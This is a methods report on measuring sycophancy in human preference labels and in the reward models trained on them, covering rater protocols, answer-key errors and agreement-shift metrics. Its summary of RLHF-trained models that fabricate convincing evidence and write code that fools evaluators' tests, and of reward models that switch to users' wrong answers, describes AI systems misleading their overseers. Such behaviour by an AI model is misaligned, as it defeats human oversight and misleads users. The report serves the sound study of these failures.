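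Suppose a company tells its raters to be on their guard against flattery and gets these results:

| Instructions | W (user wrong) | R (user right) | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current | 60% | 90% | 75% |
| New | 75% | 75% | 75% |

Under the new instructions, raters side with mistaken users 25 percent of the time, down from 40 percent, and with correct users 75 percent of the time, down from 90 percent. Both rates fell by 15 points, so the raters contradict people more often but are no better at telling true from false. If every user in the test set were wrong, the company would miss this over-correction. It would see accuracy rise from 60 to 75 percent and adopt the instructions.

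Pooling all the labels can still mislead an evaluator who includes a few users who are right. If 80 percent of users were wrong, the new instructions would raise pooled accuracy from 66 to 75 percent. In real conversations, users may be right much more often. If they were right 70 percent of the time, the same instructions would lower accuracy from 81 to 75 percent.

Balanced accuracy is also limited because it gives both kinds of mistake equal weight. A company that cares most about false medical beliefs might accept a lower R to get a higher W. Evaluators should therefore report W and R as well as their average. They also need enough labels to estimate each one, so the sample-size calculation applies to each half of the test set separately.

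### When the answer key is wrong

A few random mistakes in the key do little harm. Suppose the key has the correct and incorrect answers swapped on a share k of the items, and raters are as accurate on those items as on the rest. If their true accuracy is a, the measured accuracy is

a(1 − k) + (1 − a)k.

If 5 percent of the answer key is wrong, a true accuracy of 80 percent is measured as 77 percent and a true accuracy of 85 percent as 81.5 percent, so a true gain of five points is measured as 4.5 points.

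Errors in an answer key may not be random, because the people who write it can share a popular misconception with the raters. If 6 items in 100 have a wrong key for this reason, raters without help choose the mistaken answer on all six and get full marks for them. Raters who get a good reference text choose the correct answers and score six points lower than the unaided raters, when they should have scored six points higher. A poor key therefore puts a protocol that supplies evidence at a particular disadvantage.

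Errors in the answer key also matter more when accuracy is already high. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues, 2026) studies how to choose which answers experts should label to correct an unreliable AI judge. One of its experiments used 58 trivia questions on which the user had voiced a wrong answer. The language model could give either the correct answer or the user's, and it was wrong 3.1 percent of the time. A single mistake in the key could account for up to 1.7 of those 3.1 points. The key also supplied the corrections to the AI judge, so any mistake in it would have pushed the model towards a false answer and then counted that answer as correct.

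Sharma and colleagues took about 75 of their misconceptions from TruthfulQA, a set of questions that many people answer wrongly, and about 50 from a podcast on health myths. GPT-4 generated the rest, and one of the researchers checked these using web searches and GPT-4. The researchers warn that some of the supposed misconceptions may be true, and recommend more thorough checking for a definitive test.

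An item's wording can penalize knowledgeable raters even when the key is technically correct. One entry on the list is "an exponential always grows faster than a polynomial function". The word "always" makes it false, since a polynomial can grow faster for a while. But a rater who remembers that a growing exponential eventually overtakes every polynomial has a good reason to accept the statement, and would lose a mark for doing so.

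An evaluator can catch some of these problems after collecting the labels. Items on which careful raters mostly reject the official answer should be rechecked, preferably by someone who does not know which protocol produced which labels. That person should also recheck a random sample of the other items, because if she checked only those where the new protocol's raters disagreed with the key, every correction would favour the new protocol. Any correction to the key must apply to all arms.

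### A rater test with 266 misconceptions

In 2023, Sharma and colleagues used their list of misconceptions to test whether people prefer a persuasive falsehood to a correction. In each prompt, a user stated a misconception and asked for comments. A version of Anthropic's Claude 1.3, trained to be helpful but not to avoid harm, wrote one answer endorsing the misconception and one correcting it. The researchers instructed it to deceive people subtly and convincingly in the first answer and to refute the belief in the second.

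Five crowdworkers judged each pair, which gave 1,330 comparisons. They saw only the prompt and the two answers, and had to say which was better without looking anything up. None of them had written the prompts, so the researchers expected their labels to be more reliable than ratings by the mistaken user.

To grade difficulty, the researchers asked Claude 2 whether each claim was true, sorted the claims by the probability it gave to "true", and divided them into eight levels of about 33 claims each. The ten-percent claim landed in level 3. The scale is less informative than it looks because Claude 2 gave 76 percent of the claims a probability below 1 percent, so roughly the first six levels consist of claims it rated almost certainly false.

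People tended to prefer the correction, but less reliably at the higher levels. A reward model also sometimes scored the endorsement higher. The decline in people's reliability suggests that a language model's uncertainty is a rough but usable guide to what people find difficult. Counting how often unaided raters get a claim wrong in a pilot would measure difficulty more directly.

For each misconception, the researchers generated 4,096 endorsements and kept the one that a reward model scored highest. They describe no such selection for the corrections, so the crowdworkers were comparing a highly polished falsehood with a more ordinary refutation. This is a reasonable test of how people would cope with a very persuasive model, but it probably overstates how often they would fall for everyday flattery.

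All the users in this test were wrong, so it measured W but not R. The test also used only one protocol, so it shows that unaided raters make mistakes but not how many they would avoid if they could check the facts.

### Helping raters to check facts

Jain and colleagues at Google DeepMind studied that question with a different task. Their raters judged whether single sentences were accurate instead of choosing between two answers. The study measured factual accuracy but not agreement bias, because it did not vary what the user believed. The 1,918 sentences came from answers that Google's Gemini gave real users in late 2023 and early 2024. All raters could search the web.

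An AI fact-checker built on Gemini 1.5 Pro provided the help. It split a sentence into separate claims, searched the web, picked out relevant quotes, explained whether each claim was accurate and gave a verdict on the sentence. The researchers ran it 50 times on every sentence, discarded badly formatted results and used the most common verdict. They took the share of the remaining runs that agreed with this verdict as the fact-checker's confidence.

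Across all the sentences, the AI fact-checker was right 87.7 percent of the time, and individual raters without help were right 75.1 percent of the time. On the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was 62 percent or lower, it was right only 60.5 percent of the time, while a majority vote of unaided raters was right 71.3 percent of the time. Using the majority vote on those sentences and the AI's verdict on the rest gave 89.3 percent accuracy overall, slightly better than the AI alone. The researchers chose the 62 percent cut-off on the same sentences they used to measure this gain, so the gain may be somewhat smaller on new ones.

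They then ran ten arms to find out what kind of help would improve human judgment on the 280 uncertain sentences. One arm had no AI help. In the others, raters saw one of the following:

- the fact-checker's search results
- the search results and the quotes it had selected
- one of six combinations that included its reasoning, verdict or confidence
- a debate, consisting of one full output that argued the sentence was accurate and another that argued it was not

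Each rater worked in only one arm, and the researchers recruited raters for 256 hours of work per arm. Raters with AI help also saw warnings that the help could be misleading.

Raters without help were right 67.3 percent of the time. A figure caption in the paper gives 69.3 percent, but only 67.3 fits the separate results for sentences the AI got right and sentences it got wrong. The table shows the five arms with no bonus or further practice for which the paper gives overall accuracy.

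| What raters saw | All 280 sentences | AI verdict right | AI verdict wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI help | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results | 68.7% | No significant change | No significant change |
| Search results and quotes | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| Search results, quotes, reasoning and verdict | 69.8% | 86% | About 45% |
| Debate | 64.9% | No significant change | No significant change |

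The figure of about 45 percent follows from the other two in its row and the AI's accuracy of 60.5 percent.

Showing raters the AI's reasoning and verdict helped them a great deal when the AI was right and hurt them about as much when it was wrong. On sentences the AI misjudged, raters who saw its full argument did about 16 points worse than unaided raters. Jain and colleagues call this over-reliance. Adding the AI's confidence to the full argument did not solve the problem. Raters were then right 84 percent of the time when the AI was right, but they still did significantly worse than unaided raters when it was wrong. Showing a verdict and a confidence score without the reasoning also led to over-reliance. Showing only the verdict led to a smaller drop, which could be due to chance.

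Showing raters search results and quotes, without telling them what to conclude, was the only form of help that significantly improved overall accuracy. The debate had little effect, though a better one might help more. Raters may have ignored it because it was twice as long as the next longest form of help and the AI had not been trained to argue both sides.

### How solid the gain from quotes is

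The six-point gain from quotes has a p-value of 0.023, so a difference at least this large would arise about 2 percent of the time if quotes had no effect. But the researchers compared nine forms of help with the baseline. If none of them worked and the comparisons were independent, there would be about a 19 percent chance of at least one p-value this low. Quotes were significantly better than only two other forms of help, the debate and the combination of verdict and confidence. They were not significantly better than the full argument with its verdict.

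Some of the gain may have come from raters taking longer. Every form of AI help slowed them down, and quotes slowed them more than some other forms did. No arm gave unaided raters the same extra time, so the study can't separate the effect of the quotes from the effect of the time.

Other arms offered raters a bonus equal to their hourly pay if they got at least 80 percent right. With the bonus on offer, unaided raters got 68.9 percent right and raters with quotes got 72.4 percent. This smaller difference could easily be due to chance. Raters offered the bonus still relied too much on the AI's full argument.

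The most serious doubt comes from a later round, open to everyone who had taken part before. By then many raters had practised. Without help, they were right on 74.1 percent of the 280 sentences, slightly more than the earlier group with quotes. Quotes no longer made a significant difference, and the full argument with confidence now lowered accuracy to 70.0 percent. A company whose regular raters have months of experience may therefore gain little from a protocol that works well with newcomers.

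These results also depend on the choice of sentences. On the 1,638 sentences where the AI was more confident, it was right about 92 percent of the time, judging by its overall score, so raters would usually have been right to follow its verdict. Jain and colleagues report that AI help did improve human accuracy over the full set, though not to the level of the AI alone. AI fact-checkers based on current models are likely to make fewer mistakes than one built on Gemini 1.5 Pro. Raters might then benefit more, on average, from seeing the verdicts, but still miss most of the remaining errors.

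For preference labels, an evaluator would need to combine this analysis with the one for users' beliefs. She should report accuracy separately for four cases, with the user right or wrong and the assistant right or wrong. The case where both are wrong deserves particular attention. A sycophantic assistant will endorse the user's mistake and supply quotes to support it, so both will be wrong more often than if their errors were independent.

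### When training makes wrong answers more convincing

Known-answer items measure how well raters judge a particular set of answers, but training then changes the model's answers. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether people find it harder to spot a model's mistakes after the model has trained on a reward meant to imitate human judgment.

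The study used two small models of that period, one that answered questions about long stories and argued for its choice, and one that wrote programs. Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes to check each answer against the story, and ten students with programming experience had ten minutes to check each program. Each group judged answers to 250 questions, from both before and after training, without knowing which were which. A false approval is a wrong answer that the evaluator accepts as correct.

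| Task and training reward | False approvals before | False approvals after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, reward model trained on judgments of such arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% | +24.1 points |
| Stories, reward model trained on Chatbot Arena votes | 46.7% | 70.2% | +23.5 points |
| Programs, reward for passing two simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% | +18.3 points |

False approvals rose by 24.1 and 18.3 percentage points, which the paper's abstract reports as percent. The relative increases were 59 and 62 percent. The models hardly became more accurate. After training, the story model fabricated more convincing evidence and contradicted itself less, while the programming model wrote code that was harder to read but passed the evaluators' own tests. The evaluators put no less effort into checking these answers. They used the full three minutes on stories written both before and after training,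 and spent slightly longer on the programs written after training.

There are good reasons to doubt that ordinary training has effects this large. *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, 2026) examined the code and found that the story model usually saw only the beginning of the story during training. In about 86 to 88 percent of cases, the part it saw did not contain enough information to answer the question. The reward models did not see the story at all. Neither the story model nor the reward models could therefore learn much about which answers were correct, so training mostly rewarded arguments that sounded good.

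Chandna and colleagues reran the version based on Chatbot Arena votes with the full stories, a newer model and some other changes. In this rerun, accuracy rose from 49 to 72 percent during training. They did not repeat the part with human evaluators or rerun the two versions behind the figures of 24.1 and 18.3 points. However, the other story version was missing the same information, and about a third of the programming problems were also cut short.

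The size of the effect may be specific to a flawed set-up, but the human results still show that people can get worse at judging answers when the answers change. None of these users had stated a belief, so the study does not show an increase in sycophancy. It does give evaluators a reason to update their items, because a protocol tested only on incorrect answers from the model before training may look better than it will perform later. The evaluator can add incorrect answers from the trained model, or from best-of-N sampling, and have fresh raters judge them under both protocols.

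### From test items to ordinary prompts

Most prompts that raters see have no answer key, and a gain on known-answer items may not carry over to them, partly because the two answers to an ordinary prompt may not differ in factual accuracy. If they differ in only 30 percent of ordinary pairs, a protocol that makes raters 10 percentage points more accurate on those pairs, and changes nothing else, improves 3 percent of all labels.

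The gain on those pairs may also be smaller than on the test items. The evaluator has matched the test answers for length, tone and confidence, so they differ in little besides accuracy. Ordinary answers differ in many ways. When Hosking and colleagues had people rate the overall quality of answers, refusals lowered the score most, and factual errors had a much smaller effect. A rater may notice a mistake in a friendly, detailed answer and still prefer it to a correct answer that is short and cold.

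Raters may also behave differently if they realise they are being tested. Items like those of Sharma and colleagues are easy to recognise, because in each one a user states a well-known myth and asks for comments. After a dozen of these, a rater could work out that the answer that contradicts the user is always right. Including items where the user is right removes that shortcut, but raters could still tell from the format that facts matter. Hosking and colleagues also found that people who had first checked answers for specific errors gave overall scores that followed those errors more closely than other people's scores did. This suggests that knowing facts matter could affect the labels.

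The bonus arms in the study by Jain and colleagues are weak evidence in the other direction. Raters in those arms knew that their bonus depended on their accuracy score, but their unaided accuracy was only 1.6 points higher than without the bonus, which was not a significant difference. However, those raters already knew that their job was to check facts. People who normally choose whichever answer they like better have more room to change their behaviour.

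To make test items harder to recognise, the evaluator can rewrite them in the style of real prompts and mix a few of them into ordinary work, at the same rate in every arm. To check whether recognising test items changes how raters work, she can tell a random half of the raters in each arm that some items have known answers. If this raises accuracy, raters who spot the test items on their own are probably trying harder on them too. Raters may also slow down when they recognise a test item, so time per item is another clue.

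A check on ordinary prompts is still needed. The evaluator can draw a random sample of ordinary pairs that both arms have labelled and ask fact-checkers which answer in each pair is more accurate, without telling them what the raters chose. Many pairs will drop out because neither answer is more accurate or because nobody can determine which one is. If the new protocol raises accuracy by eight points on the test items and two on the remaining pairs, the two-point gain is the better estimate of how much it improves the label set. However, fact-checkers are expensive, and Jain and colleagues expect reliable expert labels to become harder to obtain as AI systems improve.

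## Changing the user's stated opinion and measuring how labels move

Known-answer items show how often raters prefer the wrong answer. Some raters choose it because they follow the user's opinion, and others would choose it whatever the user thought. To measure how much the opinion affects raters' choices, the evaluator changes it and keeps both answers the same.

### One pair of answers, three versions of the user

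An evaluator writes three prompts that ask how much of the brain people use. The user adds "I think we use nearly all of it" in one, "I think we use only ten percent of it" in another, and no opinion in the third. The evaluator pairs each prompt with the same two answers, one accepting the ten-percent claim and one correcting it. Different raters see different prompts, so if their choices differ by more than chance would explain, the user's opinion caused the difference.

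Both answers have to make sense in all three conversations. An answer that begins "You're right" would sound odd as a reply to a user who said the opposite, and raters might reject it for that reason. Real sycophantic answers often begin that way, so the test may understate how much agreement sways raters in ordinary conversations.

The wording should change as little as possible. When Sharma and colleagues tested whether stated beliefs sway language models, they used the same template for right and wrong beliefs: "I think the answer is …, but I'm really not sure." That template would also suit human raters. The UK AI Security Institute found that the type of input, its perspective and the user's professed certainty each affected how sycophantic models were, and people may respond to the same cues. If the mistaken user sounded confident and the correct user hesitant, the evaluator could not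 separate the effect of the opinion from that of the confidence.

No rater should judge the same claim twice, so the evaluator rotates the versions among raters. One rater sees the brain claim with a correct user, a claim about vaccines with a mistaken user, and a claim about sugar with no opinion, while others see these claims in different combinations. Every rater then contributes to all three conditions, so differences in skill between raters largely cancel.

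### The agreement shift

As before, R is the share of labels that favour the correct answer when the user is right, and W is the share when the user is wrong. The agreement shift is

agreement shift = R − W.

A positive shift means raters lean towards the user, and a negative shift means they over-correct by leaning against the user. Suppose a company compares its current instructions with two new versions. The mild version tells raters to prefer a correct answer even if it contradicts the user. The strong version tells them to be suspicious of any answer that agrees with the user.

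| Instructions | R (user right) | W (user wrong) | Agreement shift | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current | 85% | 65% | +20 points | 75% |
| Mild | 80% | 74% | +6 points | 77% |
| Strong | 70% | 80% | −10 points | 75% |

The evaluator has to report the shift and the accuracy together, because either one alone can mislead. Balanced accuracy is the same under the current and strong instructions, even though the strong version doubles the share of labels that go against users who are right, from 15 to 30 percent. The mild version cuts the shift by 14 points but raises balanced accuracy by only two, because R falls by five points while W rises by nine. A shift of zero doesn't guarantee useful labels either, since raters who flip coins also have a shift of zero.

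Rater accuracy on the prompt with no opinion can be used to predict the effect of hiding users' opinions. If raters under the current instructions choose the correct answer 80 percent of the time when the user says nothing, a correct opinion raises their accuracy by five points and a mistaken one lowers it by 15. Hiding opinions should then raise balanced accuracy from 75 to about 80 percent. If raters were right only 70 percent of the time without an opinion, correct opinions would help them more than mistaken ones hurt, and hiding opinions would make the labels less accurate on this test.

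An average shift can hide opposite responses to the user's opinion. If a tenth of raters always side with the user and another tenth always side against them, their effects cancel. When each rater judges a few dozen items, the evaluator can estimate each rater's shift and see how widely the shifts vary.

Huang, Fu and Ren (2026), in *SyPS*, also needed two numbers, one for how often a model validated users and one for how much its verdict changed with the wording. They tested nine language models and presented each situation in eight ways, for example with a user who was confident, distressed or looking for reassurance. Some models validated users at a high rate whatever the wording. Others did so less often under a neutral prompt but changed their verdict more when the wording changed. The sensitivity score averages the absolute differences between versions, which removes their direction,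 so the paper reports direction separately. The agreement shift also has to keep its sign, because +10 and −10 need opposite remedies.

The shift is harder to measure than accuracy. If the chance errors in R and W are independent, the standard error of R − W is twice that of (R + W)/2, so detecting a change of a given size in the shift takes four times as many labels. With 1,250 independent labels per arm, a study can detect a five-point rise in accuracy, but only a change of about ten points in the shift. It could detect a fall in the shift from 20 points to 6, but could easily miss a fall from 20 to 15. The prompt with no opinion needs additional labels.

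### When raters can't see the opinion

If a protocol hides the user's opinion, raters see the same screen whether the user is right or wrong. R and W can then differ only by chance, so the true shift is zero. This zero is not evidence that the raters are less biased, because they had no opportunity to side with the user.

This holds only if the protocol also removes indirect clues to the user's opinion from the question's wording and the answers. The evaluator can run the company's deletion procedure on real prompts and ask a separate group to guess each user's view. If they guess correctly more often than chance, the remaining text still reveals the opinion, and the agreement shift can still measure the opinion's effect on the labels.

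Hiding the user's opinion does not change the rater's own beliefs. To measure the effect of those beliefs, the evaluator asks raters beforehand whether they think each claim is true. She then compares the accuracy of raters who hold the misconception with that of raters who do not. In the invented results below, a quarter of raters hold it.

| Protocol | Raters who hold the misconception | Other raters | All raters | Agreement shift |
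|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opinion hidden | 30% | 90% | 75% | 0 points |
| Opinion hidden, reference text supplied | 62% | 90% | 83% | 0 points |

The reference text made the labels eight points more accurate but didn't change how far they moved when the user's stated opinion changed. The belief data show that the whole gain came from the people the text was meant to help.

About a week before labelling, the evaluator can ask raters whether they believe the test claims, mixing these with unrelated claims. Raters asked just before labelling may stick to what they have just said, and those asked at the end of the session may have changed their minds because of the assistant's answers. If she leaves a random group of raters unasked, she can also check whether the questions affected the labels.

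The belief may not explain the whole 60-point gap in the first row. People who think we use ten percent of our brains may also read less carefully or know less in general, so they might score lower on any item. Most people hold some misconceptions and not others, so the evaluator can compare each person's accuracy on claims they had wrong beforehand with their accuracy on claims they had right, adjusting for each claim's difficulty.

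### Labels from the person who wrote the prompt

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia conjecture, but do not test, that labels from a prompt's author produce more sycophantic reward models and policies than labels from independent raters. Testing this conjecture also requires belief data. An author who sincerely states a misconception necessarily believes it, but an independent rater may not.

Authors may have a further reason to prefer agreement, because any correction is aimed at them. Flattery tends to appeal more to the person who receives it than to an onlooker. Similarly, job candidates' efforts to make a good impression affect the interviewer's ratings more than an observer's.

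Studies of AI users fit this idea but do not test it. In Naveed and Fain's *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026), 398 people used one of four versions of the same model to discuss policy questions or get feedback on their emails. One version was instructed to put accuracy before agreement. In a separate test, where a simulated user kept pushing a wrong or alternative answer, this version was right 81.9 percent of the time, compared with 59.6 percent for the ordinary version, which had no special instructions. But people rated the accurate version as less respectful and less satisfying than the other three. They may have disliked its manner more than its accuracy, since it was also instructed to point out flaws in their reasoning. The two deliberately sycophantic versions did not get significantly better ratings than the ordinary one.

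*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* reports another experiment, in which 500 people tried a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging AI. Of these people, 54.6 percent chose to continue with the sycophantic one. They were especially likely to say they chose it because it understood them best, but no more likely than others to say their choice gave the most useful advice. An independent rater has no wish to be understood by the AI. However, the decision-makers Conlon and Schwardmann studied did not prefer the more sycophantic chatbot, so any difference between authors and independent raters may depend on how personal the subject is.

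A direct test would begin with people whose beliefs the evaluator has already recorded. They write prompts about the claims, and a model produces one endorsing and one correcting answer to each. The author and several independent raters then label the same pair. Suppose they choose the correct answer this often when the author is wrong:

- authors: 40 percent
- independent raters who share the misconception: 50 percent
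- independent raters who do not share it: 85 percent

If 30 percent of the independent raters share the misconception, their labels are 74.5 percent accurate, which is 34.5 points better than the authors' labels. Ten of those points come from the effect of being the author, and the other 24.5 come from the independent raters who don't hold the misconception. If 80 percent shared it, the independent labels would be 57 percent accurate and the gain would be 17 points.

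In the theory behind the conjecture, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia take the log-odds that raters choose the endorsing answer and average them over mixed pairs. If the average is positive and the reward model can fit the preferences exactly, endorsements get a higher mean reward than corrections. In the example, authors choose the endorsing answer 60 percent of the time, which gives log-odds of ln(0.60/0.40), or about +0.41. Independent raters choose it 25.5 percent of the time, which gives about −1.07. The reward model would therefore learn to favour the false belief only from the authors' labels.

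The test also needs authors whose opinions are right. They will tend to prefer the correct answer because it endorses their opinion, so their labels may be more accurate than those of independent raters. Self-agreement should therefore widen the gap between R and W, but it won't necessarily lower accuracy everywhere. For authors, this gap is not strictly an agreement shift, because the evaluator can't assign their opinions at random, and authors who are right about the brain may be better informed than those who are wrong.

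The existing Community Alignment labels allow a first look at the question. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), which introduced the dataset, reports that the 3,603 annotators first compared answers to prompts the researchers supplied, then wrote their own prompts and compared answers to those. *PLURAL* (2026), which presents another preference dataset, used only the annotator-written prompts from Community Alignment, so the two kinds can be separated. Researchers could then use the validity grader that Bhattacharjee and colleagues built to test whether the same person favours validating answers more often when she wrote the prompt.

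A difference would still be hard to interpret. Annotators always wrote their own prompts second, and their instructions asked them to raise something that was important to them or represented their values. Fatigue, practice or the more personal subject could change their choices. The instructions also told them to rely solely on their own opinions and preferences, so they had little reason to set their beliefs aside with either kind of prompt.

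### When the user's opinion is evidence

Some of the agreement shift may be reasonable. Suppose 80 of 100 raters know the right answer and always choose it. The other 20 don't know and side with the user, because in their experience users are usually right about such questions. R is then 100 percent, W is 80 percent and the shift is 20 points, even though no rater is trying to please the user.

If the 20 uncertain raters flipped coins instead, the shift would disappear and balanced accuracy would stay at 90 percent. But labels on ordinary prompts could get worse. If real users are right 70 percent of the time, label accuracy is 94 percent when unsure raters defer to the user and 90 percent when they flip coins.

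Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, found a related pattern in language models. They took multiple-choice questions that four models could answer correctly, added a statement supporting a wrong option and varied the statement's source. The models followed the user more often than a neutral third party, but they followed an apparently credible source, such as an expert, far more often than the user. It made little difference whether the user or only an independent grader would see the answer. Much of what looks like flattery may therefore come from these models giving too much weight to claims in the prompt.

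Models that resisted users also tended to resist better sources. In a test where half of the suggestions would have corrected a model's mistake, Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's suggestion 21 percent of the time and Claude Sonnet 5 did so 78 percent of the time. When a more credible source made the suggestion, the rates were 27 and 98 percent. People may behave differently, but raters whose instructions warn them against agreeing with users might also start to ignore good information.

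The evaluator can check for this by attributing the same claim to a third party. In one version the user writes, "A friend of mine thinks we use only ten percent of it," and takes no side. In another, the friend holds the correct view. If raters find the friend as credible as the user, both sources give them the same information, but raters can contradict the friend without contradicting the user. The evaluator then subtracts the shift in labels when the friend's opinion changes from the shift when the user's opinion changes. The difference estimates how much raters favour agreement with the user in particular.

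Suppose the user's opinion shifts labels by 20 points and the friend's opinion shifts them by 12, so 8 points are specific to the user. New instructions then reduce the user's shift to 12. If the friend's shift is still 12, the instructions have removed the favouritism and left raters as responsive to information as before. If the friend's shift has fallen to 4, the 8 points of favouritism remain, and raters have only become less willing to rely on anyone's opinion.

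The subtraction can mislead when one source is more credible than the other. A user describing her own symptoms knows more about them than a friend does, so the control suits general facts better than personal matters. Raters might also suspect that a user who quotes a friend privately agrees with the friend. Another version that attributes the correct claim to a textbook would show whether raters still respond to a source they should trust.

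### What experiments with human raters have tested

No published experiment appears to have shown human raters the same two answers while changing the user's stated opinion. Sharma and colleagues switched opinions only in tests on language models, and in their test with crowdworkers every user's opinion was wrong. Naveed and Fain varied the AI's behaviour, not the opinion that a rater saw.

Users in existing label sets state their opinions with varying force, but nobody assigned those opinions at random. Bhattacharjee and colleagues graded how open each user seemed to disagreement. On contested claims in Chatbot Arena, the margin in favour of the more validating answer was 18.8 points when the user seemed hostile to disagreement and 6.0 when the user seemed ambivalent. In HH-RLHF the margins were 19.5 and 11.7 points, while in Community Alignment the pattern was reversed, at 6.2 and 11.6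 points. The topics and answers also differed between the groups of users, and in Chatbot Arena the user and the voter are the same person, so these figures can't show how an independent rater responds to a forceful opinion.

Caprini, Goldberg and Jimenez Duran registered the experiment with the closest design in May 2026 (*The supply and demand of AI sycophancy*). They planned to have 800 American adults answer multiple-choice questions and rate an AI's response to 30 of them on a five-star scale. Each person answers first, and the software then randomly assigns the AI to agree or disagree. The design records the rater's belief on every item. But because the AI agrees or disagrees with the rater's own answer rather than another user's opinion, the experiment is more relevant to labels from a prompt's author than to labels from independent raters.

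The most informative comparison involves people who answered wrongly. The AI sometimes repeats their wrong answer and sometimes gives a different wrong answer. Both responses are false, so a higher average rating for the first would show an effect of agreement rather than accuracy. A pair with one correct and one incorrect answer would not isolate this effect, because the two answers also differ in accuracy.

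Caprini and colleagues also randomise when people see the correct answer. Half rate the response before seeing the correct answer, as annotators normally do, and half rate it afterwards. If people favour their own wrong answer only before they see the correct one, they were probably mistaken about the facts. If they still favour it afterwards, they probably like agreement for its own sake, and better evidence would not remove that part of the bias. The registration contains no results. An evaluator could adapt the design to independent raters by showing them another person's answer in place of their own.

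## Testing a reward model trained on each label set

A protocol improves the finished assistant only if its effect on the labels also appears in the reward model's scores for new answers. To check this, the evaluator trains one reward model on each label set and runs the same tests on all of them.

### Training matched reward models

The reward models should differ only in their labels. Every arm labelled the same pairs, so the evaluator can train each model on the same prompts and answers and change only which answer is marked as preferred. She also uses the same number of labels, learning rate and number of passes through the data. If one protocol was slower and produced fewer labels, she can drop labels at random from the larger set.

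All the reward models also need the same starting model. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested two public reward models of the same size that came from the same training pipeline but started from different language models. When a user suggested a wrong answer to a school maths question that the reward model had originally got right, one model switched to the wrong answer 25 percent of the time and the other 51 percent. A difference that large could easily hide the effect of a protocol. The starting model should also have no earlier training on preference labels, because it would otherwise already carry the biases of those labels.

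If a protocol hides the user's opinion from annotators, the evaluator should attach their labels to the original prompts, which include the opinion, before training the reward model. A reward model trained only on neutral prompts learns nothing about how to score answers to users who state a belief. With the original prompts, it can learn that the better answer stays the same whatever the user believes.

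Training results vary by chance, for instance with the order of the examples, so the evaluator repeats each run with several random seeds. Suppose the reward gap varies between seeds with a standard deviation of 0.15, and the new protocol lowers it by 0.3. With one run per label set, the standard error of that difference is about 0.21, so the difference could easily be due to chance. With five runs each, the standard error is about 0.09. Changing the seed doesn't account for chance in which raters were chosen, so she can also draw a new sample of raters, with replacement, for each run.

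Two extra reward models make the results easier to interpret. One is trained on the answer key instead of the raters' choices, which shows how well this starting model can do with perfect labels. The other is trained on a random half of the baseline labels and compared with a model trained on the other half, so any difference between the two models is noise.

Test prompts must use claims that do not appear in training. If the training pairs include the claim that people use only ten percent of their brains, a test prompt saying that most of the brain lies idle is too similar. The evaluator should also keep some whole topics, and some ways of stating an opinion, out of training. *From Constitutions to Control* fitted rewards using feedback on poems and maths solutions, and reserved written arguments for a final test. It also kept both versions of each text, one from a user who liked it and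 one from a user who did not, on the same side of the split.

The same paper includes an experiment on gender bias that comes close to a matched comparison. The researchers had 400 labeled pairs of answers recommending a job to a man or a woman. They switched labels that went against gender stereotypes with a probability that rose from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.2. They then trained five existing reward models on each version of the labels with fixed settings. The smallest step changed about 9 percent of the labels. A label switched at one step stayed switched at every later one, which kept the versions as similar as possible.

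The researchers measured the effect in policies trained on the answers each reward model selected. As they switched more labels, the policies recommended stereotypical jobs more often. The policies also recommended stereotypical films more often, although the labels did not cover films, so bias in labels can affect behaviour on new topics. However, the researchers added the bias artificially and ran each setting with only one seed, so the experiment doesn't show how much a realistic change of protocol would matter.

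### Why accuracy on held-out labels misleads

Developers often judge a reward model by how well it predicts held-out labels. If those labels come from the same protocol as the training labels, they contain the same bias, and the reward model can score well by reproducing it. Sharma and colleagues found that whether an answer matched the user's beliefs helped predict whether people chose it in HH-RLHF. A reward model that rates such answers higher will predict more of those choices.

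Suppose 20 of 100 held-out labels are on mixed pairs where the user is mistaken, and raters chose the endorsing answer in 12 of those 20. Two reward models each predict 60 of the other 80 labels correctly. On the mixed pairs, one model always scores the endorsing answer higher, so it matches 12 more labels, for a total of 72. The other always scores the correcting answer higher, which is accurate in all 20 pairs but matches only 8 more labels, for a total of 68.

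The comparison between protocols can go wrong in the same way. In the earlier example, 90 of 100 raters held a misconception until evidence persuaded 30 of them to switch. A reward model that favours the false answer predicts 90 percent of the original labels, but no reward model can predict more than 60 percent of the new ones. Held-out accuracy would fall by 30 points because the labels had become more accurate.

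A reward model can score well on a general benchmark and still favour a user's wrong answer. One of the reward models Fein and colleagues tested led the public RewardBench 2 leaderboard at the time, ranking the right answer first on 89.4 percent of items. The same model switched to the user's wrong answer on 51 percent of the maths questions. The evaluator should score every reward model against the same answer key, using prompts in which users state right and wrong beliefs.

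### Four measurements

The evaluator calculates the reward gap separately for each prompt from a user with a false belief. She averages these gaps to get the overall gap and counts how many are positive. Two further measurements use questions with a fixed list of answers. The reward model ranks the answers first with no opinion in the prompt, then again after the user suggests one.

| Measurement | Prompts or questions used | What it records | Better result |
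|---|---|---|---|
| Reward gap | User holds a false belief | Average lead of endorsing over correcting answers | More negative |
| Share of positive gaps | User holds a false belief | Share of prompts on which endorsing answers score higher on average | Lower |
| Switching rate | Reward model ranked the right answer first without an opinion | How often it moves to a wrong answer that the user suggests | Lower |
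| Helping rate | Reward model ranked a wrong answer first without an opinion | How often it moves to the right answer when the user suggests it | Usually higher |

The average gap can improve without any change on the prompts where the reward model favours false beliefs. Suppose a baseline reward model has a gap of −1 on 70 prompts and +0.5 on 30, for an average of −0.55. Under a new protocol, the 70 negative gaps fall to −1.5 and the other 30 stay the same. The average falls to −0.90, but the reward model still favours false beliefs on 30 percent of prompts.

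Raw gaps also depend on the scale of the scores. One reward model that Fein and colleagues tested on RewardBench 2 scored preferred answers an average of 10.7 points above rejected ones, while another scored them only 2.8 points above, although the models had similar accuracy (85 and 80 percent). Matched reward models should differ less, but training on more consistent labels still tends to produce larger scores. To adjust for scale, the evaluator can divide each gap by the standard deviation of the rewards for that prompt and report the result beside the raw gap.

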